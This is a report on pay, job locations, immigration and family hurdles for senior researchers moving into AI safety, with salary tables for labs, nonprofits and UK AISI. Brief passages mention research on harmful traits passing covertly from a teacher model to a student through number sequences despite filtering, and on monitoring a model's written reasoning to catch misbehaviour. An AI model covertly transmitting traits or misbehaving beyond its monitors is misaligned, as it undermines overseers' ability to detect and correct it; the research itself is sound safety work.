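# Pay, relocation and immigration hurdles for senior researchers moving into AI safety

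## Who is wanted and what a move requires

AI safety research is technical or policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Universities, charities, governments and AI companies employ people to do it, many of them in a few cities in the United States and Britain. Besides the research itself, an established researcher who wants to join from another field has to consider what the job pays, where it is, whether a foreigner can legally take it, and how the move would affect their family.

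AI safety work is more varied than the name suggests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a nonprofit that trains people for the field, grouped it by what researchers do day to day. Empirical researchers write code and run experiments on AI models, for instance to test for dangerous abilities or to keep an untrustworthy model under control. Theorists do mathematics. Policy researchers turn technical findings into things a government can act on, and others work on compliance standards, tracking where AI chips go, or physical security. In one empirical study, junior researchers at Anthropic had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too. Harmful traits passed between models in the same way,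 even through rigorous filtering, but only when both models shared the same base model.

Four kinds of employer pay senior researchers to work on AI safety. Universities can let professors turn to safety without changing jobs. Safety nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, are charities or nonprofit research organisations whose main work is AI safety. Among government institutes, the most relevant to this report is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which studies risks from advanced AI for the British government. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. These labs have separate roles for safety research and for building safety methods into products. They fill the product roles largely from their own engineers, so an outside academic is mostly a candidate for the research posts.

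In this report, a senior researcher is someone with an established record who can lead research without supervision, typically a professor, a principal investigator (the head of a university research group) or a research lead in industry. AI safety employers define seniority a little differently. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, interviewed hiring managers and described a composite "research lead" who can take a study from first question to publication and whose publications and collaborations show recognised expertise. But BlueDot also notes that few people can claim five years of direct experience in AI safety and that a few impressive projects can stand in for a long career, so employers who report a lack of senior people may have in mind someone as young as thirty.

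### Many juniors, few supervisors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by Weronika Zurek (2026), is the fullest account of the people the field lacks. In late April 2026 she gathered all the posts and documents she could find on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. She concludes that in technical research, good programmes produce many young researchers, but experienced people who could mentor them are scarce. Research managers, who run other people's projects and need not be brilliant researchers, seem especially hard to find.

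Young researchers mostly enter the field through fellowships, which are short mentored research placements. MATS (2026) advertised a typical ten-week fellowship for autumn 2026, with a stipend, a computing budget, housing and travel. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such programmes in 2026.

The same range appears, with its method, in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), an announcement by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes. The range is a projection over twenty named fellowships, based partly on private information and partly on extrapolation from data that stop in late 2024. The twenty include policy fellowships, although Zurek gives the figure under technical research. The total also probably counts some people twice, because a newcomer may well go through SPAR, a mentored research programme, and then MATS. The exact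 number is uncertain, but even half the projected intake would be a great many people to supervise, since Kairos and Constellation put the whole existing research workforce at "a few thousand".

The interviews Zurek relies on most address why that should hold the field back. John Teichman of MATS spoke with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They said one senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with money in the bank still cannot grow. It stops taking people who need training and looks for those who can set their own direction from the first week. A bad hire now uses up scarce supervision as well as salary, so managers want strong evidence before they commit. They most trust having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a colleague who has, and rate this above credentials, interviews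 and even publications. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but were held back by internal limits on headcount.

Teichman's interviewees also expected AI tools to make the imbalance worse, because experienced engineers notice when a coding model has produced something badly designed, while juniors often accept it. The organisations expected demand for junior people who carry out other people's plans to fall over the next two to five years. How reliable such forecasts are is unknown. Yams, Jones and colleagues also published predictions from an earlier round of 31 interviews in 2024, but when a reader asked how these had fared, MATS replied that nobody had expressly checked.

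Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, argue that the tightest shortage is of generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage operations or found organisations. In their experience, a research vacancy draws dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may draw between none and five. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked 38 leaders of organisations whom they struggled to hire. They named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field, but not senior researchers. 80,000 Hours concluded that nobody needs ten years' experience to contribute. Its more specific advice, that a course or fellowship plus one to three years of relevant skill can be enough, does not cover technical research roles, so it conflicts with the MATS interviews less than it first appears to.

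None of this is strong evidence. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". Zurek acknowledges that she had been around AI safety for only four months when she published, that some of her sources are old or unreliable, and that she relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside the part on grantmaking. It is often unclear in her sources whether "research" includes policy research. Some of the publishers also run programmes that could benefit from their findings. MATS runs fellowships and ends its report with an appeal for donations, BlueDot recommends its own course, and the Kairos and Constellation post that reported a shortage of generalists also announced a residency for them. They may all be right, since people tend to start programmes where they see a gap. But none of these sources includes a count of vacancies that stayed open for lack of a senior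 researcher.

Several groups of employers, asked separately, report too few people who can lead safety research and supervise others. This doesn't settle whether a professor from another discipline would fill that gap, and the interviews differ in emphasis on this point. BlueDot found managers willing to accept a record of excellence from outside the field, provided the candidate cares about the problem and has thought about it. Teichman's interviewees wanted a reference from someone they already knew.

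### One professor's decisions

A hypothetical mathematics professor in São Paulo, aged forty-five, wants to spend the next decade on AI safety. She has a permanent post, a partner who practises law and two children at school. The obvious place for her is theory, which Kidd described to The Cognitive Revolution as "a lot of mathematics". It includes foundational work on what it means for a system to be an agent and on how agents interact. Theory has fewer openings than empirical work. In Kidd's breakdown of the programme then running, work on agency made up about 12%, against 27% for evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and 26% for interpretability (the study of what happens inside them).

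Her first difficulty is getting an offer. Her papers show that she can lead research, but nobody in the field has worked with her, and Teichman's interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references. A fellowship would let people in the field work with her, but the autumn one at MATS ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, in the middle of the teaching term, and its stipend was $5,000 a month. A doctoral student can accept those terms easily enough, but a professor needs leave from her department and still has a mortgage to pay.

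If she gets past this and an employer is interested, she then has to settle pay. The figure to compare is total compensation, meaning the value over one year of salary, bonus, equity and the employer's pension contributions. Equity means shares or rights to shares in the employer, which usually arrive over several years and may be hard to sell. A charity has no shares to offer, so its total compensation can be far below that of a company paying a similar salary. She would also be giving up a permanent job, which has value beyond its pay.

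A researcher can't properly judge a salary without knowing the rent where she would live. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London. Policy work limits the choice of location further. Zurek notes that people working on American policy will probably have to live in Washington, or at least spend a lot of time there, and that those working on European policy will probably need to be in Brussels.

A senior researcher moving to another country also needs permission to work there. In most cases that means sponsorship, an employer's formal support for a foreign worker's visa or work permit, so she has to choose her employer and country together. A small nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone may hesitate even if it wants to hire her. Some government posts require security vetting, the background checks that governments run for sensitive work. Vetting often requires years of residence or a particular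 nationality, and a strong research record can't substitute for either.

Her household may be the hardest part of the move. Her partner and children would be dependants, people whose right to live in the new country depends on her visa, and whether dependants may work varies by country. Even if her partner may work, a Brazilian law licence does not entitle its holder to practise in California or England. If the second income disappears, pay that looked adequate earlier may no longer be enough, and she would have to start again. I have presented the decisions in sequence, but a family will go through them more than once.

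She can also keep her professorship and change what she works on. For a mathematician, this is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that even in interpretability, an empirical subject, people outside the labs do world-class work on models a step behind the best ones. He thought access to frontier models matters more for research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. By staying, she mostly loses the company of other safety researchers, and with it the chance to work with people who might later hire her.

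### When a hurdle screens someone out

Every selection process turns people away, often rightly. In this report, a hurdle screens a researcher out when it stops her for reasons unrelated to how well she would do the research. It would be reasonable to reject the São Paulo professor because her ideas about agency are poor. But she would be screened out if she couldn't get a visa in time or her partner couldn't work, since neither has any bearing on the quality of her ideas.

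*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, long shots and people in the wrong stream. It puts those who could not get a visa, were in the wrong place, or could not make the funding or dates work in a separate group, because these obstacles have nothing to do with talent. Such obstacles can also arise well before an offer. One candidate interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* pointed out that a multi-day, in-person work test already requires travel, time away and perhaps a visa.

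Vetting rules exclude some people who would have done the research well, though an institute that handles secrets may be right to keep them. Low pay is harder to classify as either a useful filter or an obstacle. BlueDot reports that small organisations which cannot match the salaries of big technology companies look for people whose motivation goes beyond money, and motivation plausibly affects the quality of the work. But willingness to take a pay cut also depends on savings, rent and the number of children at home, so a wealthy candidate with lukewarm conviction can accept a salary that a committed one with three dependants may have to refuse.

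The larger problem is that employers can count the candidates they lose to visa refusals, but not the researchers who never apply because of immigration rules or family concerns. Suppose a hundred professors abroad would do the research well and would like to do it. Seventy decide not to apply because of visas or family, and three of the thirty who apply can't get a permit. Employers would record three losses among thirty applicants, which seems minor, although these obstacles had kept out seventy-three of the hundred.

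Those numbers are made up, and nobody has the real ones. The evidence of a shortage has the same gap, because it comes almost entirely from employers and training programmes, who can describe only the people who reached them. A reader who commented on Zurek's review similarly complained that "talent" usually means talent in the United States and Europe, where most of the fellowships and jobs are. Finding the missing seventy would require surveying mathematicians in general, most of whom have never thought of applying, and separating those whom a hurdle stopped from those who were happy where they were.

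## Comparing pay at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies

Researchers can often find out the salary for an AI safety job before applying. Many of the field's employers are in California, which since 2023 has required all but the smallest employers to include a salary range in job advertisements. The law does not require them to list shares or bonuses, which at a frontier lab can be worth as much as the salary.

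### What employers advertise

OpenAI advertised at least three safety research posts between April and September 2026. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* post involves studying whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The other two, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, are in the company's safety systems department. The agent safety post is the best paid of the three. For that post, OpenAI doesn't ask for earlier work on safety and welcomes people who have only recently come to think the subject matters, but it wants demonstrated strength in machine learning engineering or a similar kind of research.

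In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a technical safety post with a much narrower pay range than OpenAI's. This is the oldest of the lab figures below, and the pay has probably risen since.

At Google DeepMind, pay depends heavily on rank. The post of *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) requires at least a first degree and two years' experience, and *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* has the same salary. A professor would look for a more senior post, such as *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*. But that post requires six years of experience in machine learning and language modelling, which rules out most people from other disciplines, however senior they are.

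METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now advertises salaries close to those at AI labs. In March 2026 it offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for the role of *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional people. By August the range for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was higher at both ends, and a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, who investigates cyber attacks, could earn still more. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" but gives no figures, so applicants may need to ask which range applies to them.

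FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit with an office in Berkeley, offered experienced machine learning scientists far less, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site. According to a note on the site, AI generated the listing's text, so the figure needs checking with FAR.AI.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists its pay for each level in its *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to technical researchers. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, pays closer to a university salary, often on fixed-term contracts. Much of its work is only loosely related to AI safety, such as an August 2026 post on protecting ageing industrial control systems from cyber attack.

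*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best pay figures for American academics. The data end in 2021, and the average includes doctoral students and part-time teachers, so a full professor will usually earn more than the average. Because the figures cover only the United States, professors elsewhere will have to use their own salaries as the baseline.

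| Employer and post | Salary per year | On top of salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, misalignment | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity, bonus for some staff | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, monitorability | $250,000–$445,000 | Equity | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, technical safety | $315,000–$340,000 | Equity, possible incentive pay | January 2026 |
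| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, research scientist | $174,000–$253,000 | Equity | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity | August 2026 |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 | Retirement match, no equity | August 2026 |
| METR, evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | Retirement match, no equity | August 2026 |
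| METR, research | $250,000–$450,000 | Retirement match, no equity | March 2026 |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000, by location | Not stated | Undated |
| AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension worth 28.97% of base | August 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute, one post in fundamental research | £82,500 | Staff benefits | August 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | £57,000–£58,482 | Staff benefits | August 2026 |
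| US universities, AI researchers of all ranks | $87,000 on average | Outside work | 2021 |

Pay varies widely even among nonprofits. METR's lowest and highest salaries for evaluation work are each more than twice FAR.AI's. METR's own pay has also changed a great deal. A METR advertisement, apparently from late 2023, offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. In August 2026, the evaluation range started about 80% higher, though the jobs aren't identical.

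UK AISI's top salary is well below the lowest salary at METR in Berkeley at any recent exchange rate. However, it is about two and a half times what the Alan Turing Institute in London pays a senior research associate.

The top rows may not apply to the mathematics professor from São Paulo, because she would work on theory and most of these posts are for people who train or test models or build the systems used to do so. FAR.AI invites senior researchers "with a strong vision" to propose new directions, which fits her better, but its salaries are among the lowest American ones in the table.

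### How to read a package

Offers combine several kinds of pay that differ in how certain they are and how soon they arrive. Base salary is the only part a researcher can safely count on for mortgage payments.

A target bonus is what the employer expects to pay if things go as planned. Google DeepMind's senior staff post has a 25% target, which adds $65,500 to the lowest salary and $91,250 to the highest. Cash pay would therefore run from about $328,000 to $456,000 if the bonus is paid at target, and could be less in a worse year.

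Equity is much harder to value. Suppose a private company offers a researcher a salary of $400,000 plus shares that it values at $1.2 million, released in equal parts over four years. At the company's valuation, the offer comes to $700,000 a year, but she forfeits half the shares if she leaves after two years. She may also have to wait a long time before the company lets her sell any, and by then the price may have fallen well below the one in her offer letter. Her salary depends on the same company, so she could lose her job just as the shares lose value. A cautious person might count the shares at half their stated value, which makes the offer worth $550,000 a year, and check that her family could live on the salary alone.

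How much a researcher should discount shares in a pay offer depends on the company. Google's parent is publicly traded, so its employees can usually sell shares soon after receiving them, and the main uncertainty is the price. At a private company, she should ask when staff were last able to sell, at what price, and what happens to her shares if she resigns. OpenAI describes its equity as "generous" in its misalignment job advertisement but gives no amount, so she can't compare it with other pay until she has an offer.

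A pension contribution stated as a percentage may apply to only part of an employee's pay. At its highest level, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays £145,000 and contributes a further 28.97% of base salary to a pension. About half of the £145,000 is a separate "technical allowance", which doesn't count towards the pension contribution. In October 2025, when the institute advertised the role *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the base at this level was £68,770, which gives a contribution of about £19,900. By August 2026 the base had risen to £74,605 and the contribution to about £21,600. The current package is therefore worth roughly £166,600, some £20,000 less than it would be if the percentage applied to the full £145,000.

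Between the two advertisements, the base salary rose by £5,835, or 8.5%, and the allowance fell by the same amount, so the total stayed at £145,000. If existing staff moved to the new figures, a researcher at this level got no extra salary, only about £1,700 more in pension contributions. Level 6, which pays £125,000 to £135,000, has the same base salary as the top level, so promotion from Level 6 to the top level does not increase pension contributions.

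Even the lower figure is a large contribution by the standards of the labs. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an older advertisement for a post at Anthropic, included a British pension match of 4% of salary. Someone on those terms would need to earn about £540,000 for the company to contribute as much as UK AISI does. However, the main civil service scheme pays a retirement income set by a formula, so the pension may be worth more or less to a researcher than the £21,600 her employer contributes, depending on her age and how long she stays.

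METR matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary. A researcher earning $286,000 who saves about $22,900 a year would receive the same amount from METR. Federal contribution limits keep the match from growing much beyond that at higher salaries.

### What AI researchers earned between 2001 and 2021

Job advertisements show what employers offer at one moment. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to payroll data held by the US Census Bureau to find out what people actually earn and what happens when they leave a university. They followed 42,000 researchers over two decades, and counted someone as an AI researcher if the field that person had published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as machine learning or computer vision.

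Between 2001 and 2021, the pay gap between the highest-paid researchers in industry and those in universities grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. The pay needed to be among the top 1% in industry rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars, so actual pay in 2021 was somewhat higher.

Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry earned $158,000 on average, about 70% more than the $93,000 earned by men in universities. Women in industry earned $113,000, about 47% more than the $77,000 earned by women in universities. By 2021, the top earners in industry made five times as much as the top earners in universities. The averages were calculated by averaging the logarithms of people's pay and converting the result back into dollars, which gives a few enormous salaries much less weight than an ordinary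 average would. This is a sensible way to describe a typical researcher's pay, but dividing companies' total spending on pay by the number of staff will give a higher figure.

Three years after leaving a university for industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than researchers of the same field and age who had moved to another university in the same year. Across all sciences the advantage was 23%. These are the most useful figures for someone considering a move, because people who change jobs tend to get a rise wherever they go, and both groups had changed jobs. If an academic earning $100,000 would end up on $110,000 by moving to another university, a similar academic who went into industry would earn about $179,000 on the AI figure.

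The 63% figure is a poor guide to the raise a senior professor would get by moving to industry. In this study, "industry" means any employer outside higher education, which includes hospitals and would include a nonprofit such as METR. Many of the researchers over 45 who left went into health care, and this age group was much less likely than younger leavers to join information companies. The job changes took place between 2004 and 2018, before the release of ChatGPT and the bidding for researchers that followed. People also choose to leave partly because they have had a good offer. The matching removes some of this bias, but it can't show what a professor who turned down industry would have earned there.

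The payroll data also understate pay on both sides of the comparison. They include shares and options once these count as wages, but not options that someone still holds or gains made after the shares arrive, so they understate pay at the top of industry. They also leave out most consulting fees, so they understate what professors make. Even with those fees left out, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job between 2017 and 2021. A professor who consults regularly can make a more accurate comparison by adding that income to her university salary.

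The study is good evidence that industry pays AI researchers more than universities do, and that the difference had become very large at the top by 2021. It doesn't separate safety researchers from other researchers, so it can't show whether they earn less than colleagues in the same company. The job advertisements are a better guide to what a safety researcher would be paid in 2026.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

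In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, gives rough estimates of about $50,000 a year for postdocs, around $1 million for many researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for a small number of stars. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

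Epoch AI argues that star researchers needn't be hundreds of times better at research to earn hundreds of times more. It draws on what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability turn into large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and several weaker people can't do the same job between them.

Of the two factors, reach is easier to show with numbers. If an improvement to a chatbot is worth $1 a year to each of a billion users, and the best researcher's version is 5% better than the next person's, the difference is worth $50 million a year. For a plumber who is also 5% better than his nearest rival and does 300 repairs a year at $200 each, the difference is worth $3,000 a year, because he can do only one repair at a time. Pay across occupations roughly fits this pattern. In the figures Epoch AI uses, actors at the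 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

Paying millions for a slight edge also makes sense only if a company can't get the same result by hiring two slightly weaker people. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab with enough computing power to run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher learns something from three of the ten, and a very good one learns from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't close the gap, because she will tend to learn from the same two experiments.

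Finally, competition between labs raises pay. A lab with no rivals could hire the best researcher for a little more than she would earn elsewhere and keep most of the value she adds. When several labs want her, each can bid up to what her edge is worth to it. Epoch AI adds that the labs see themselves as racing for an enormous prize, so even a small improvement in their chances seems worth a fortune. This could push pay above the level that benefits society, much as stock traders spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster.

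Epoch AI acknowledges that its analysis is rough. Its pay figure for ordinary lab researchers comes from a website that collects salaries, and its figure for top researchers comes from news reports. Top researchers may also earn more because they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, or because they manage large teams. Most importantly, nobody has a good measure of researchers' ability, so it is hard to tell whether a large pay gap comes from a small or a large difference in ability. The theory therefore explains how such salaries could arise, but doesn't show that they did arise this way.

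The effect probably carries over to safety research only in part. A safety method built into a popular model reaches every user, just as a better training method does, but it raises pay only if an employer profits from that reach and will bid for the researcher. An outside evaluator whose findings persuade a government to prevent a disaster may do far more good than someone who improves a chatbot, but no one makes $50 million a year from that work. This suggests that safety researchers can expect star pay mainly when their skills are also valuable for building products. Advertised salary ranges for safety jobs are wide, but they don't settle the question because labs are unlikely to recruit their stars through public job listings.

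### Whether safety work means a pay cut

People often say that working on AI safety means earning less. It depends almost entirely on where someone starts.

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a nonprofit usually takes a pay cut. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an ordinary lab researcher earns $1 million a year. At that level, moving to METR's evaluation team would cut her pay by about 50% to 70%, and moving to FAR.AI would cut it by more than 80%. Much of that loss would be equity. OpenAI pays safety researchers salaries of $250,000 to $500,000, nearly the same as METR, so if the estimate is right, at least half of a lab researcher's pay must come in some form other than salary. Her monthly pay might therefore change little if she moved to METR, and how much she felt she had lost would depend on what she expected the shares to be worth.

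A researcher who moves to a safety team within her own lab has no obvious reason to expect a pay cut. OpenAI's advertised salaries for safety roles are high by ordinary standards, but the advertisements don't show whether colleagues of the same seniority on other teams get larger grants of shares.

An American professor earning $150,000 would nearly double her salary at the bottom of METR's pay range for evaluation work. At FAR.AI she could gain $40,000 or lose $30,000, depending on where she fell in its range. A few professors would lose money even at METR, because the best-paid 1% of American academics in AI already earned at least $392,000 in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In London, a senior research associate at the Alan Turing Institute who joined UK AISI at Level 5 would go from about £58,000 to between £105,000 and £115,000.

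Almost any American or British salary in the table would probably be higher than the São Paulo professor's current pay, but rent, tax and her partner's lost income may offset much of the increase.

Comparing salaries also leaves out the value of a permanent post, which can change which offer is better. Suppose the professor on $150,000 has an offer of $190,000 from a nonprofit that depends on grants. If such jobs last five years on average and she would then need a year to find another, she would be paid for five years out of six, or about $158,000 a year on average. Her raise would be about $8,000 rather than $40,000. These assumptions are arbitrary, and somebody with a good record might find work in a month. But a professor may have a sound financial reason to turn down a higher salary and keep a permanent post.

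A leave of absence removes most of this risk for as long as it lasts. *AI poaching*, an article that Jewish World Review carried in July 2026, names several academics who joined AI companies this way, including Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alexander Imas at Google. They had written about the economic benefits of advanced AI, which is quite different from safety research, but a university that grants leave for one could grant it for the other. Part-time arrangements are less certain. Before ChatGPT, several big labs let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer.

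### Gaps that keep people out and gaps that move them around

Two complaints about pay in AI safety often appear together but concern different people. The first is that pay keeps good people out of the field, and the second is that it leads others to join AI companies.

Pay keeps a researcher out of AI safety when the best safety job she can get pays less than her current one. A machine learning engineer who earns $600,000 at a bank and can't get an offer from an AI company might decline METR for this reason. So might a well-paid American professor whose only safety offer is from a small nonprofit. Pay can't be the whole explanation for most academics, since METR or UK AISI would pay them more. If they stay away, it is more likely because they don't want to give up a permanent post or relocate, or because they have trouble getting an offer.

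Pay affects where a researcher works within AI safety when she would accept any of several safety jobs and chooses the best paid. A British academic on £58,000 would earn more at UK AISI and much more at an AI company. If she chooses the company, she stays in the field, but UK AISI loses her, as does anyone who wanted her to examine AI companies from outside.

That loss matters more for some kinds of work than others. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for industry published about two-thirds fewer papers a year and took out far more patents. They argue that universities remain well placed for long-term safety work and independent evaluation, which commercial incentives may neglect. But research on how to train a safe frontier model may go best inside a company that trains one. OpenAI also lists publishable research among the duties of its monitorability post,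 although only "when results advance the broader science of alignment". A researcher who intends to keep publishing should ask who decides whether results meet that condition and how often permission to publish has been refused.

High pay may attract younger researchers more than senior ones. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than average researchers ten years in. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each matters. Akcigit and colleagues likewise found that the rise in departures came mainly from younger researchers. Older researchers may care less about money, have more to give up, or get fewer offers, and any of these would produce the same pattern.

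An employer can tell the two problems apart by asking candidates who turn down offers where they chose to work instead. If most took safety jobs at labs, the employer is losing them to competitors within the field. If most stayed in banks, product teams or universities, something is keeping them out of AI safety, and it may be pay. This would still miss people who never applied, who for UK AISI could include most of the lab researchers it would like to hire.

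## Finding where the jobs are

A researcher who would accept the pay at METR or UK AISI still has to work where those organisations want her. Most AI safety jobs are in California, Britain or the eastern United States. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the jobs by location, but partial counts exist.

### Employers by place

Alongside its job board, 80,000 Hours publishes a list of organisations tagged by subject and location. The list had 45 organisations tagged for AI safety and policy on 11 November 2026, not counting two entries that only gather vacancies from many employers.

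| Tag | Organisations (of 45) |
|---|---|
| US West Coast | 22 |
| Remote, global | 16 |
| US East Coast | 15 |
| UK | 11 |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 |
| Asia, Africa or Latin America | 0 |
| Visa sponsorship | 12 |

The rows add up to more than 45 because an organisation can have more than one tag. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and UK AISI each count towards both the West Coast and the UK. Of the 45 organisations, 30 have a West Coast tag, a UK tag or both.

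The remote row makes the field look more open than it is. Only four of its sixteen organisations (Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum) have no regional tag. The other twelve may hire remotely for only some of their jobs. In *Jobs*, a web page of vacancies from February and March 2026, both of FAR.AI's remote posts were in operations, and METR wanted its senior research engineer or scientist to be in the San Francisco Bay Area.

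All twelve organisations with the sponsorship tag are among the thirty on the West Coast or in the UK. A missing tag may only mean that 80,000 Hours hasn't confirmed whether the organisation offers sponsorship. Four organisations have both the remote and sponsorship tags, so the mathematics professor from São Paulo might be able to join one with or without moving. They are FAR.AI, METR, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the Alignment Research Center, whose theoretical work is probably closest to hers.

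The list has gaps and at least one mistake. ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge but is tagged as Europe outside the UK, so the British total should be 12. Google DeepMind has only a UK tag, although the salaries it advertised earlier in 2026 were in dollars. The zero for Asia is partly due to labelling, because Concordia AI, which works on AI safety with a focus on China, appears under relations between China and the West. The 80,000 Hours list also omits AI Safety Asia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which were both on Effective Altruism's opportunities board in June 2026. It leaves out the government institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore that The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* mentions. 80,000 Hours chooses which organisations to list, so the zero is good evidence of what its readers will find but much weaker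 evidence of where people do the work.

The list showed 248 open roles at the 45 organisations, 95 of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The true total is probably higher, since 16 organisations, including METR and UK AISI, had no number beside their names.

The one older count of vacancies by city dates from around March 2023, when a forum user filtered the 80,000 Hours job board and found 112 roles in AI safety and policy, of which 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 elsewhere or remote. It is now out of date, partly because UK AISI did not exist yet. It also counts vacancies, whereas the 2026 figures count organisations, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the field has spread out since.

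Better figures may be on the way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes how a contractor for MATS spent several weeks that spring estimating the headcount and spending of every AI safety organisation he could find. He expected MATS to publish the results later that year. Such counts are hard because some people hold positions at several organisations, and many organisations turned out to be websites that someone had started and then abandoned.

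### How few employers post the vacancies

An analysis covered 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies posted on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. Anthropic accounted for 253 of the 645 vacancies at AI companies, and UK AISI for 215 of the 386 in the public sector. Together, they posted about 13% of all the vacancies, although 540 organisations used the board.

The analysis does not examine location, except to note that most public-sector roles were in the United States and Britain. But if two employers post an eighth of the vacancies, the location of their offices matters a great deal. If Anthropic opened a large safety team in another city, that could change where the jobs are more than a dozen new nonprofits would.

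Research jobs were more evenly spread across types of employer than these figures suggest. The board labels each vacancy with the main skills it needs, and it listed research for 239 vacancies at AI companies, 205 at nonprofits, 196 at universities and 186 in the public sector. Someone who applies only to AI companies therefore misses most of the research jobs. Universities are also the employers most likely to be outside the usual cities, though the German university posts in *Jobs* were junior, such as a doctoral place in Stuttgart and a research assistantship in Bonn.

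Vacancies that need both research and management are probably the closest match for a senior researcher. There were 148 of these in three years, or 4% of the total, including 24 at UK AISI. Senior job titles are a poor guide to which jobs involve research, since only about 30 of the 349 vacancies for directors, heads, chiefs and similar roles listed it as a main skill.

These numbers exclude jobs that organisations fill without advertising, and senior posts may be badly underrepresented, according to the analysis itself. One advertisement can also lead to several hires, and an employer may advertise the same job more than once.

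### Why the jobs cluster

AI safety jobs are concentrated in the Bay Area partly because the AI industry was already there. *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs*, from the American policy institute Brookings, attributes the concentration of digital industries to pools of specialised workers, the benefits of being near similar firms, and markets in which a few platforms take most of the business. It also cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his team showing that most disruptive technologies of the past twenty years stayed concentrated where they began. A lab that trains its models in San Francisco will tend to put its safety researchers there too, and nonprofits that recruit from the labs have a reason to be nearby.

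In May 2024, City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco* reported that what is now UK AISI, a government institute headquartered in London, would open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit from Silicon Valley. Its London team then had just over 30 people. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British government promised it another £120 million. That could pay for many more jobs in London, though the announcement doesn't include a figure for staff spending.

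Some safety work also requires models that the public can't use. A company is unlikely to let an unreleased model run on systems it doesn't trust, so people who test such models have to work for the company or for a body with an agreement that gives it access. UK AISI has such agreements, all voluntary, with the major developers. In the spring of 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

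UK AISI's access to new models is less secure than it looked. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter, published in September 2026, in which UK AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review. The British AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent. An evaluator choosing between London and Berkeley should therefore ask which models she could test, though a theorist can mostly ignore the question.

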